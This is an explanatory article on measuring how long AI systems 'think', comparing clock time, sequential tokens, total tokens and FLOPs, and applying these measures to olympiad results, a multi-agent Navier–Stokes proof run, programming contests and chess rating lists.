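# Clock hours, tokens and floating-point operations as measures of how long an AI system thinks

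## What can be counted when a language model thinks

The thinking time of an AI system is the time, or the amount of computing work, that a language model spends on a problem before it returns an answer. Developers often state it in hours, especially for hard mathematics problems. This figure is harder to interpret than it looks to people who measure their own work in hours, because the amount of reasoning a model produces in an hour is not fixed. The same model generates text at very different speeds on different hardware, and a developer can run a thousand copies of it on one problem at once. An hour's run may therefore produce a few hundred pages of reasoning or more than a thousand books' worth.

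"It thought for an hour" can refer to elapsed time, the length of one line of reasoning, the total text generated or the total arithmetic done. When one copy of a model works alone at a steady speed, these quantities rise together, so the choice between them matters little. They diverge when several copies run in parallel or the hardware changes.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and on average it is somewhat shorter than an English word. To produce one token, the computer passes the text so far through the model's network of numerical weights. This operation, a forward pass, yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software selects one token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, a doctoral thesis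 on making generation faster, writes the procedure as a product of conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the pass for one token cannot begin until the previous token exists. Generating n tokens therefore takes n sequential steps, and elapsed time grows with the length of the text no matter how many processors are available.

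A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out its working before it answers. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening this working, reports that it can be very long. The working consists of ordinary tokens, each needing its own pass, and it usually makes up most of what the model writes. In eight customer-service episodes that *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor design, examines, reasoning accounted for 86% of the model's tokens, and messages to customers and software tools made up the other 14%. A chain is one continuous sequence of reasoning tokens, each generated after the ones before it.

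Some techniques produce more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping the draft up to the first token that fails the check. This speeds up generation without changing the statistical distribution of the text or the number of tokens in the chain. Diffusion language models start from masked positions and fill in several per pass. Because they produce those tokens in parallel, the length of the text no longer gives the number of steps taken to generate it.

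### Ways to spend more on one problem

The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) allow up to 131,072 tokens, including both reasoning and answer, for a single attempt at a competition mathematics problem. A developer can also have the model criticise its finished answer and then revise it. This also adds tokens that must be generated in sequence, because the criticism depends on the answer and the revision depends on the criticism.

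The alternative is to run several chains, called threads, on the problem at the same time. In the simplest version, the threads never communicate, and some rule turns their independent attempts into one answer. A majority vote selects the most common final answer. In best-of-N selection, a scoring program or another model picks the attempt it rates best. Voting uses no additional tokens, but having a model read and compare the attempts adds a stage that can start only when they are finished.

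In one procedure that Yang and colleagues test, the model writes three candidate answers, each with the full allowance of 131,072 tokens, and then receives one more allowance to choose among them. Total output can reach 524,288 tokens, but if the model writes the three candidates at the same time, at most 262,144 tokens have to be generated one after another.

Thinking is harder to count in agents, which are model instances that work in a loop, calling tools such as a program runner, reading the results and continuing. They often exchange messages with other instances too. *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements on Sudoku puzzles: a single chain, a parent thread that hands out work and collects the results, and threads that message each other directly. In the message-passing version, each cell of the grid has its own thread.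 The thread waits for messages until only one value is possible, then sends that value to the threads for the same row, column and block, and stops. On 9×9 grids, this took 14.9 seconds on average, compared with 59.6 seconds for the version with a parent thread.

Messages also allow a chain of dependent reasoning to pass from one agent to another. Suppose one agent writes 20,000 tokens and sends its result to a second, which has been waiting for it and then writes 30,000 more. The answer required 50,000 tokens in sequence, although neither agent wrote more than 30,000.

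### The four counts and how they connect

Clock time is the time from the start of a run to its answer. The longest chain is the largest number of tokens that had to be generated one after another before that answer. A chain can continue from one thread to another through a message. Liu and colleagues report this count as "sequential tokens", separately from seconds. Total tokens are all the tokens generated in the run, across all threads. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that the hardware carries out.

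For one uninterrupted chain, a simple relation holds:

clock time = tokens ÷ generation speed

Generation speed is the number of tokens a model produces per second in one chain. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, an article on an open-weight Chinese model, gives a maximum output of 384,000 tokens and a speed of 78.1 tokens per second. At that speed, a chain of the maximum length would take about 82 minutes.

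Dividing tokens by output speed gives only uninterrupted generation time, because Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, measures that speed from the moment the first piece of text arrives. This leaves out the wait before then, which grows with the length of the input. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* found that for two GPT-5.6 models the wait grows more than proportionally with input length. The division also leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for its tools.

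Engineers also use tokens per second for throughput, the combined output of a machine that serves many chains at once. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* lists one Nvidia B200 chip at 44,489 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while each user receives 50. Dividing a chain of 180,000 tokens by the larger number would give four seconds instead of an hour. Putting more users on a chip raises its total output but slows the text for each user, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X*, so generation speed is partly a business decision.

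When a model generates several threads at once, clock time depends on the longest chain of dependent tokens rather than the total number of tokens, because the run cannot finish before that chain does. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) measured this in small driving models that fill in a fixed template of 300 to 500 tokens about the road scene. Some fields, such as the weather and the state of the road, do not depend on each other, and generating independent fields together cut the smallest model's reasoning time from 9.2 seconds to 2.2. Across test cases, time rose linearly with the number of tokens in the longest dependent chain. However, these were short texts with a handful of parallel fields on a single chip. A thousand long threads would compete for memory and processing, which could slow each one down.

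The length of the longest chain can be a misleading description of a run. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) reports that parallel attempts at the same problem vary widely in length, with a few far longer than the rest, and that the winner of a majority vote is usually settled well before the longest attempt ends. The longest chain may therefore have had no effect on the answer.

FLOPs track total tokens more closely than they track time. Each token requires a pass through the model, which takes roughly two operations per active parameter, meaning each model weight used to produce that token. Attention, the step that relates a new token to all earlier ones, adds more operations as the chain gets longer. Several shorter parallel chains can therefore yield more tokens than one long chain for the same arithmetic, a result that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) derives formally. FLOPs also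 include work that produces no text, which a token count misses. Feng and colleagues review "latent reasoning" methods, in which the model feeds its internal numerical states back into itself instead of writing out the steps.

### Three runs of one hour

Suppose the same model works on the same problem for exactly one hour, without pauses, in three set-ups. The last column excludes the extra computation that attention requires in long chains.

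| Run | Clock time | Longest chain | Total tokens | FLOPs, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain at 50 tokens a second | 1 hour | 180,000 | 180,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 threads at 50 tokens a second each | 1 hour | 180,000 | 180 million | 1,000 |
| One chain at 500 tokens a second | 1 hour | 1.8 million | 1.8 million | 10 |

A developer could truthfully describe each of these runs as an hour of thinking. The longest chain is the same length in the single slow run and the thousand-thread run, but the thousand threads generate a thousand times as much text. Moving the single chain to faster hardware leaves the clock time at an hour and multiplies every other count by ten.

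The speeds are realistic. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. If both maximums describe the same conditions, the standard speed is a little over 50 tokens a second. For gpt-oss-120b, the fastest of 16 providers that Artificial Analysis compared delivered 1,646.8 tokens a second, about thirty times the speed of the slowest. Whole tasks speed up less than single chains do. Cerebras, whose chips power the Ultrafast service, reports that sample tasks finished 5.6 to 6.9 times faster than on the standard service. These are the vendor's own figures, but one would expect whole tasks to gain less if part of the clock time goes to things other than generating tokens.

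A thousand threads do not need an extraordinary machine either. Together they produce 50,000 tokens a second, slightly more than SemiAnalysis measured on one B200 chip with gpt-oss-120b. The benchmark uses prompts eight times as long as the replies, so if the measured figure includes prompt tokens, the thousand threads would need about ten chips. A larger model would need more, and so would chains of 180,000 tokens, because the memory each thread occupies grows with every token.

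The fast single chain is 1.8 million tokens long, which exceeds the one million that DeepSeek's model accepts as input. A system built on that model would therefore have to stop, write notes and continue from them. The later tokens would still depend on the earlier ones through the notes, so the longest chain would still span the whole run.

### Human hours and accuracy curves

These distinctions matter in practice for two comparisons. One compares a machine's run with human task time, which is how long a skilled person needs for the same problem. The other places the run on an accuracy curve, which plots the share of problems solved against the amount of thinking allowed. The published curve covers only minutes of thinking.

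Clock time is an obvious measure for comparing a model with people, because it uses the same unit for both and shows who would have the answer first. A mathematician who needs a day would finish after each of the three runs above by the same margin. Clock time is a poor guide to how much work went into the answer, since the thousand-thread run looks more like a large department working for an hour than like one person doing so. Tokens and FLOPs do reflect the difference in size between the runs, but neither has an agreed conversion into human minutes.

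The horizontal axis of an accuracy curve shows the quantity the experimenters varied, and a new run can be placed on it only if the run is measured in that same quantity. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, plots accuracy against tokens, up to about 15,000 for one set of competition problems. At 50 tokens a second, that is five minutes. If someone relabeled such an axis in minutes at that speed and extended it, the slow single chain would belong at 60 minutes and the fast one at 600, though both took an hour. The thousand-thread run would belong at 60 minutes if the axis stood for the longest chain and at 60,000 if it stood for total tokens.

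Neither position necessarily predicts that run's accuracy. *Parallel-Probe* found that, for a fixed total budget, accuracy varied substantially with how the budget was split between the number of chains and their length. Token counts are also not safely comparable between models. On the 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for secondary-school students, Balachandran and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were within about three percentage points of each other in accuracy, although DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

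## What developers have disclosed about their hours-long mathematics runs

To compare a run with people's working hours, or to place it on an accuracy curve, we need to know how many chains ran, for how long and at what speed. Developers have published little besides the clock time for most of their long mathematics runs. The early examples come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which pre-university students attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

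### The olympiad runs of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof solved three by searching for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the one on geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports times of minutes for one problem and up to three days for the others. It also reports that AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds after receiving its problem in formal language. People had first translated all the problems by hand. The 19 seconds exclude that work, and the longer times probably do too.

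AlphaProof spent part of the three days training its own language model. For each unsolved contest problem, it generated variations, looked for proofs of them and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, which derives geometric facts without generating tokens, so even a complete token count would have missed some of the computation. The announcement does not give the number of tokens, parallel searches or chips. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described AlphaProof's methods more than a year later.

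At the 2025 IMO, a version of Google's Gemini model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit. They attribute the result partly to "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. They do not disclose the number of threads, the number of tokens or the hardware. At 50 tokens a second, one thread running for a whole 4.5-hour session would produce 810,000 tokens and a hundred threads would produce 81 million, and either total would be consistent with the announcement. The IMO's coordinators graded the solutions but did not validate the system or the way Google ran it, so the claim that it met the time limit rests on Google's own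 account.

Google's systems went from taking as much as 72 hours to taking at most four and a half, which may have been a sixteenfold gain in speed. Google disclosed too little to show whether the newer system did more arithmetic or less.

OpenAI announced the same score in 2025, 35 points out of 42, for an experimental model that it had tested itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or tools, and three former IMO winners graded its proofs. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that o1, an earlier reasoning model, thought for seconds, that Deep Research, a tool for compiling reports, thought for minutes, and that the new model "thinks for hours". He gave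 no technical details, and OpenAI withheld the cost per problem and the model's architecture. The Decoder saw hints that several agents might have been working together, so "hours" could refer to one very long chain of reasoning or to many shorter ones.

Even the clock time for a single problem is unclear. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the contest allows four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each. But 90 minutes is an average for a student, who has to work on the problems one at a time. A developer could run a model on all three at once and give each the full session, tripling the thinking time without exceeding the limit. It is unclear from these accounts which method OpenAI used. Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, attributes the breakthrough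 to "scaling inference compute from seconds to hours". Inference compute is the computing done while a model answers, so the phrase gives an amount of computing in units of time. Because of gaps like these, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with one another or with the students'.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI said in 2025 that its next step would be reasoning sessions of several days, The Decoder reported. In September 2026 it announced a run of that length, on the Navier–Stokes equations, and disclosed far more about it. These equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long asked whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's system produced a proof that this can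 happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. As of late 2026, mathematicians generally accept the result because its Lean version passed the computer's checks, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). However, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the 166-page written proof, so the written proof needs to be checked separately.

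OpenAI published figures for its run in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On September 1, after hearing rumours that others had resolved two Millennium problems, the company launched groups of agents on all the open ones and on several other questions. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their own group. The company asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and reached its answer on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, out of 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion output tokens for all the problems.

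One of the other questions concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found that a flow can break down there too, even with no external force. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution to start from. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the most useful insights from each group to others, including the group that found the proof. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available partway through the effort.

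These interventions make "88 hours of thinking" a loose description. The period includes any time people spent reading results and deciding where to send the agents. It also starts from the launch of the first agents on any of the problems, and many of the agents that eventually worked on Navier–Stokes spent the early hours on something else.

The agents' 88 hours also exclude earlier work by mathematicians, who had already made much of the progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents' work relied heavily on a technique of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the external force in their construction was not smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize.

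Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, which brings the total to about 105. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra for this stage, a less capable model than the one that found the proof. Checking is normally left out of the thinking time, but that is harder to justify here because the two versions of the proof differ. Bastounis and colleagues found, for example, that one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantively different argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI considers it possible that its models came up with two distinct proofs. If they did, some of the mathematics in the verified proof may date from the last 17 hours, and 105 hours would be the fairer clock time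 for it. OpenAI does not give the number of agents or tokens for this stage, or say whether the 130 billion tokens include it.

### The run in other units

The disclosed figures are enough to calculate most of the other measures for the run. The values in the table assume that exactly 10,000 agents worked for the whole 88 hours (316,800 seconds) and produced all 130 billion tokens.

| Quantity | Arithmetic | Result |
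|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10,000 agents × 88 hours | 880,000, or about 100 years |
| Tokens per agent | 130 billion ÷ 10,000 | 13 million |
| Average speed per agent | 13 million ÷ 316,800 seconds | 41 tokens a second |
| Messages per agent | 2.7 million ÷ 10,000 | 270, or one every 20 minutes |
| FLOPs with 100 billion active parameters | 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10²² |
| FLOPs with 1 trillion active parameters | 2 × 10¹² × 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10²³ |
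| Cost at GPT-6 Astra's list price | 130 billion tokens × $50 per million | $6.5 million |

Agent-hours are the number of agents running at once multiplied by the hours they ran. The 100 years are calendar years, counted at 24 hours a day. Calculated the same way, the Euler run used at most 5,000 agent-hours, or about seven months. The Navier–Stokes run lasted less than twice as many clock hours but could have used 176 times as many agent-hours.

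The figure of 880,000 agent-hours is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement, because the group probably did not have 10,000 agents from the start. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes an effort that grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000, though it may be combining the Euler group with the larger one. If the Euler agents were among the first to start, their solution would have arrived about 50 hours in, leaving 38 hours for the enlarged effort. With 10,000 agents, that makes 380,000 agent-hours, or about 43 years. The true number probably lies between the two figures, since some agents were working on Navier–Stokes before the Euler solution appeared. The agent count is also rough, since "on the order of 10,000" could mean 7,000 or 14,000.

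The same uncertainty affects the speed. If the agents had produced all their tokens in the last 38 hours, each would have averaged 95 tokens a second instead of 41. Neither rate is implausible, since OpenAI's standard service for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to run at a little over 50. Both averages include time spent waiting for programs to finish and for other agents to reply, so the model must have been faster than that while it was generating text.

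The total of 130 billion tokens is a more reliable measure of the run's size than the agent-hours because it does not depend on how many agents ran at any moment, but it is unclear exactly which work it covers. OpenAI attributes the tokens to "the process of resolving the Navier–Stokes problem", which may include groups that made no progress on the versions of the problem that call for a proof of smoothness. If so, more than 10,000 agents may have shared the 130 billion, and the average of 13 million per agent is too high. The total also combines output from at least two versions of the model. The later version might have needed fewer tokens for the same work, so the total does not show how many it would have used if it had run from the start.

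Dividing tokens by messages gives about 48,000 tokens per message. Few messages can have been close to that long, so most of the output was presumably reasoning and code that no other agent received.

The FLOP figures depend on a guess at the model's size, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The table applies the rule of roughly two operations per active parameter to two possible sizes, and the announcement gives no reason to prefer either. Both figures also leave out the extra computation needed for attention in long chains, for the programs the agents ran and for the text they read. Reading could add a lot of computation, because when one agent sends a message to a hundred others, the message counts once as output, but all hundred may have to process it. The announcement gives no count of input tokens, so the lower figure could be too low even if the guess of 100 billion parameters is right.

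OpenAI executives told reporters on a call that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Quanta Magazine reported that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, which implies $50 per million tokens. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $7.40 for each of the 880,000 agent-hours. Using the same approach, NPR estimated $6 million to $10 million for Navier–Stokes and $15 million to $20 million for the whole effort.

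These estimates agree well enough to settle the order of magnitude, but list prices are what customers pay, and OpenAI's own costs could be quite different. Willison notes that outsiders do not know what the internal model costs to run. It is more capable than Astra and may cost more. His calculation also covers only output, though providers normally charge for input too.

The cost can also be counted for the successful problem alone or for the whole campaign. The Pioneer quotes Brown as saying of the Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." OpenAI used 170 billion tokens on other questions before and while it solved this one, and it could not have known in advance which to skip. Someone budgeting for a similar attempt would therefore do better to start from the $15 million.

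The table omits the longest chain because OpenAI gives no figure for it, and the other numbers only set an upper limit on its length. In 88 hours, a single uninterrupted chain would reach about 16 million tokens at 50 tokens a second, or about 238 million at 750 tokens a second, the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service. The actual chain passed from agent to agent, and at some points through Codex and OpenAI's staff. The enlarged Navier–Stokes effort started from the Euler solution, so if the Euler agents began early, the reasoning behind the final proof may span most of the 88 hours. An unknown part of that time was spent waiting for tools, messages and people's decisions, and the chain did not grow during those waits.

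## The case for clock time, and what hardware does to it

Clock time is the figure developers publish most readily, and it has advantages. Olympiad rules set students a time limit, so a developer who claims to have competed under the same conditions must meet one too. The rules do not restrict how much a student thinks or writes in that time, so they contain no equivalent of a token limit.

An outsider can also check clock time without any access to the model. An organiser who releases new problems at a known time and records when the answers arrive knows the longest time a system can have spent on them. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, used this method in 2026 for a separate track for AI models. Under its rules (IOAI, 2026), each model has six hours for three problems on each of two days, and developers receive the problems when the matching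 student round starts. They run their own models and send the solutions to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The organisers could tell that an answer was late even if the developer concealed how many chips it used.

This check fails when developers time their own runs. OpenAI tested its own model on the 2025 olympiad problems, so outsiders can confirm only that the run ended before the announcement.

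Elapsed time matters most to some users because they need an answer by a certain moment. A driving model that reasons for nine seconds about the road ahead is too slow, however few tokens it writes. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes run after hearing rumours that others had solved Millennium problems, and in a race to be first, the date of the answer decides the outcome. A minute in a queue delays these users as much as a minute of reasoning, so a measure that excluded waiting would mislead them.

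### Equal hours under unequal conditions

Terence Tao made the main objection to clock time in three Mastodon posts in July 2025, shortly after the olympiad results. He argued against treating an AI tool's capability as a single quantity, because it can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help the tool receives and with how people report the results. He illustrated this with the olympiad, where each country sends six students and a team leader who may not communicate with them during the exam, and imagined ways the leader could change the format. The table pairs some of these changes with their nearest equivalents in AI runs, though Tao did not draw these comparisons himself.

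| Change to the students' exam | Equivalent in an AI run | Effect on clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Students get several days for each question | AlphaProof's runs of up to three days in 2024 | Longer |
| A machine speeds up time for the students, so that months or years pass for them in 4.5 hours | Faster chips | None, if the system uses the full session |
| The six students work on each problem together | Parallel threads that exchange messages | None, or shorter |
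| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Best-of-N selection | Slightly longer, for the selection |
| The leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient form | Translation into formal language by hand | None, if the clock starts afterwards |
| The leader steers students away from dead ends | Staff who move agents between problems | Hard to separate from the agents' own time |
| The team withdraws without telling anyone if it has no good solution | Failed runs that a developer does not publish | None |

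A limit of 4.5 hours reliably excludes only the first of these changes. Tao thought that students who might not reach a bronze medal under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones. He concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with one another or with contestants unless someone other than the competing teams had chosen the test method. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the developer had not disclosed in advance, and said he was not criticising any particular result.

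OpenAI's Ultrafast service is up to 14 times as fast as its standard one, so a 4.5-hour session could hold as much continuous reasoning as 63 hours at the standard speed. That is close to the three days AlphaProof took in 2024. Fitting two months of reasoning into a session would take a speed-up of more than 300 times, well beyond the speed differences between services on sale. A developer who wants months of work in one session has to get most of it from parallel threads.

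Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar point in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, an opinion article for Scientific American. She compared best-of-N selection to several students who work independently and then meet to choose one solution to submit. She wrote that students' scores would probably improve too if the rules allowed this. She also quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results, "including the amount of compute used". He said it also could not confirm whether people had been involved or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

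Although 4.5 hours is not an equal amount of thinking for a student and a data centre, a gold medal shows considerable mathematical ability even if the developer used a thousand threads. Tao's changes would do little for most people. An average secondary-school student with a week and five classmates would probably still score nothing on an olympiad paper. One can also argue that a fair test has no reason to forbid parallel work, since these systems can do it.

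### Programming contests and the number of chips

OpenAI had met the same difficulty in programming contests. Its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how a system called o1-ioi competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, under the contestants' conditions. It had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit at most 50 solutions to each. It generated 10,000 candidate programs for each problem, according to one passage, or for each part of a problem, according to another. Even the lower total is 60,000 programs in ten hours, or one every 0.6 seconds on average.

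The system submitted 50 of its candidates per problem and scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI calculated that with 10,000 submissions per problem, and no more time to think, the system would have scored 362 points, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

The company faced a harder choice when it rated its next model, o3, on Codeforces, a website that holds live programming contests. Contestants there earn more points the sooner they solve a problem, so a model can't be scored without a submission time. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 candidate programs, and a separate learned function ranked them and chose up to ten to submit. The ranking mattered a great deal on some problems, including one where only six candidates were correct but the first one submitted passed.

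Each candidate can be produced independently, so the time needed to produce them all depends on the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most language models run. If each candidate takes ten minutes, a cluster large enough to run them all at once would finish in little more than ten minutes, while a machine that ran them one after another would need eight days. Neither figure is a better measure of the model's thinking time than the other.

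OpenAI avoided the choice by leaving the model's own time out of the main rating. For each problem that o3 solved, it assumed that o3 had earned the median score of the people who solved it with the same number of failed attempts. The resulting rating of 2724 placed o3 above 99.8% of competitors. OpenAI reports that using o3's real thinking times, on a cluster large enough to run everything in parallel, would have given a higher rating. The published figure is therefore more cautious, but it doesn't measure speed, so a model that took three days to solve the same problems would get the same rating.

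*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a programming benchmark, also leaves the model's time out. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty d, such that a contestant with rating d has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. Under the Elo system, a contestant with rating r then solves it with this probability:

P(solve) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((d − r) ÷ 400))

The benchmark treats a model as a player and finds the rating r that best fits the problems it solved, starting from a prior assumption about likely ratings. The time limit affects the rating only through the human contestants, whose results set d. *Solvita* (2026), a paper on programming agents, follows the contest more closely, placing its system in past standings by problems solved and penalties. It uses one fixed configuration for all the contest runs, so the rating reflects that configuration as much as the model.

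### Why the same reasoning can take minutes or hours

A model could produce the same chain of reasoning twice and take many times longer the second time. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, and when it serves a single user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If the active weights occupy 100 gigabytes and the chip can read 8 terabytes a second, it cannot generate more than 80 tokens a second unless it can produce several each time it reads the weights. Faster memory raises this limit. So does splitting the weights across several chips, because each chip reads only its share, although the chips then spend time exchanging results.

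The operator can serve many users together through batching, in which the chip reads the weights once per step and computes the next token for everyone in the batch. This raises total output, but each additional user adds arithmetic and more stored text for the chip to read, so each user's tokens arrive a little more slowly.

Speculative decoding, with its small drafting model, has the opposite effect. Suppose that the small model drafts four tokens at a time, and that each has an 80% chance of passing the large model's check if the ones before it have passed. The large model supplies one token itself in every pass, so the average gain per pass is:

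1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens

With a 50% chance, the average falls to 1.9. A small model can guess routine algebra more easily than an unexpected idea, so generation speed may vary between passages even on the same machine.

The combined effect can be large. A chain of thought that takes 4.5 hours, the length of an olympiad session, at GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent standard speed of about 50 tokens a second would take 18 minutes at Ultrafast's maximum of 750.

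Clock time also includes waits for tools, other agents and a free chip, which take up a larger share of the run as generation gets faster. Cerebras' sample tasks finished only 5.6 to 6.9 times faster on Ultrafast. If generation in those tasks did speed up 14-fold and nothing else changed, everything other than generation took about 8% to 12% of the time on the standard service and 55% to 65% on the fast one.

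### Contests that fix the machine

One way to keep hardware from distorting clock time is to give everyone the same hardware, as the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize does on Kaggle. In its 2025 round, according to Nvidia's *Math Test?*, teams submitted their models and Kaggle ran them on 50 problems for up to five hours, an average of at most six minutes per problem. All of the more than 2,200 teams used Nvidia L4 chips that Kaggle supplied. Since nobody could add chips, every team had roughly the same capacity for arithmetic, and a team that wanted more threads had to accept shorter chains or a smaller model.

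The next round ended in 2026 and drew over 4,000 teams, according to NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026). The machine limited the size of the models that teams could use. A post on a discussion site for Lean users, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), put the limit at roughly the size of gpt-oss-120b. One of the top five entries made up to eight attempts at each problem, with a limit of 300 seconds, extended to 900 for hard ones. It needed an H100-class chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than an L4 has. A minute in this round therefore allowed much more computation than a minute in the last, so the contest's hours are comparable only within a round.

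On fixed hardware, a model's speed also affects how well it performs. ARC Prize, which runs another contest on Kaggle, warns entrants that gpt-oss-120b is slow on Kaggle's graphics cards and advises them not to rely on it for every decision. An entrant using the fastest commercial service could call the same model constantly, but the contest measures what a program can do with the supplied hardware.

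### Chess lists that scale the clock

People who test chess programs, or engines, have worked on this problem for about two decades. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) depend on volunteers with different computers, so they adjust the time limit to each machine. In its testing conditions, CCRL sets the limit for its main list at the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K, a processor from 2013. Testers find the equivalent for their own machine by running Stockfish 10, a well-known engine, as a benchmark. An earlier version of the rules used a different engine and gave the formula:

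T = 40 × s ÷ 48

Here s is how many seconds the benchmark takes on the tester's machine, and T is how many minutes are allowed for 40 moves. The reference machine took 48 seconds and got 40 minutes. A machine that took 28 seconds would get 23 minutes, and a Pentium 4 that took 68 seconds would get 57. Kirill Kryukov, who explained the formula, wrote that it lets engines that use a single processor search a comparable number of positions on different machines. A scaled minute is therefore closer to a fixed amount of search than to a fixed length of time.

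CCRL corrects for the speed of a processor but not for the number of processors. Its benchmark uses only one, and if an engine can use four, Kryukov counts this as the engine's own advantage and lets it raise the rating. Applied to language models, the same rule would correct for chip speed but give a system credit for coordinating several threads. In Tao's analogy, chip speed corresponds to the time machine and the coordinated threads to the team of six students.

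The scaling works less well when programs use hardware differently. A forum user called Milos objected in *Questions (and suggestions) to CCRL, CEGT and GUI authors* that the old benchmark program ignored instructions that speed up newer processors by at least 15%. A tester with such a processor would get more minutes than the machine's real speed justified. CCRL has since changed the benchmark. Simon noted in *CCRL adapted TC to current hardware* that it also renamed its limits, from 40 moves in 40 minutes to 40 in 15, and from 40 in 4 minutes to 40 in 2. The conversions are inexact, since one limit fell by a factor of 2.7 and the other by 2. Gabor Szots, a CCRL tester, replied that much of the software for running games did not accept fractions of a minute.

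Engines that run on graphics cards cause a more serious problem. In the same discussion, Alayan Feh pointed out that the benchmark measures only the central processor. Suppose two testers own the same graphics card, but one has a slower processor and so allows three minutes instead of two. An engine that does most of its work on the card then gets 50% more computation from the tester with the slower processor. A CCRL tester conceded that "GPU testing is a minefield", but added that the situation had not yet arisen because only one tester was running such engines.

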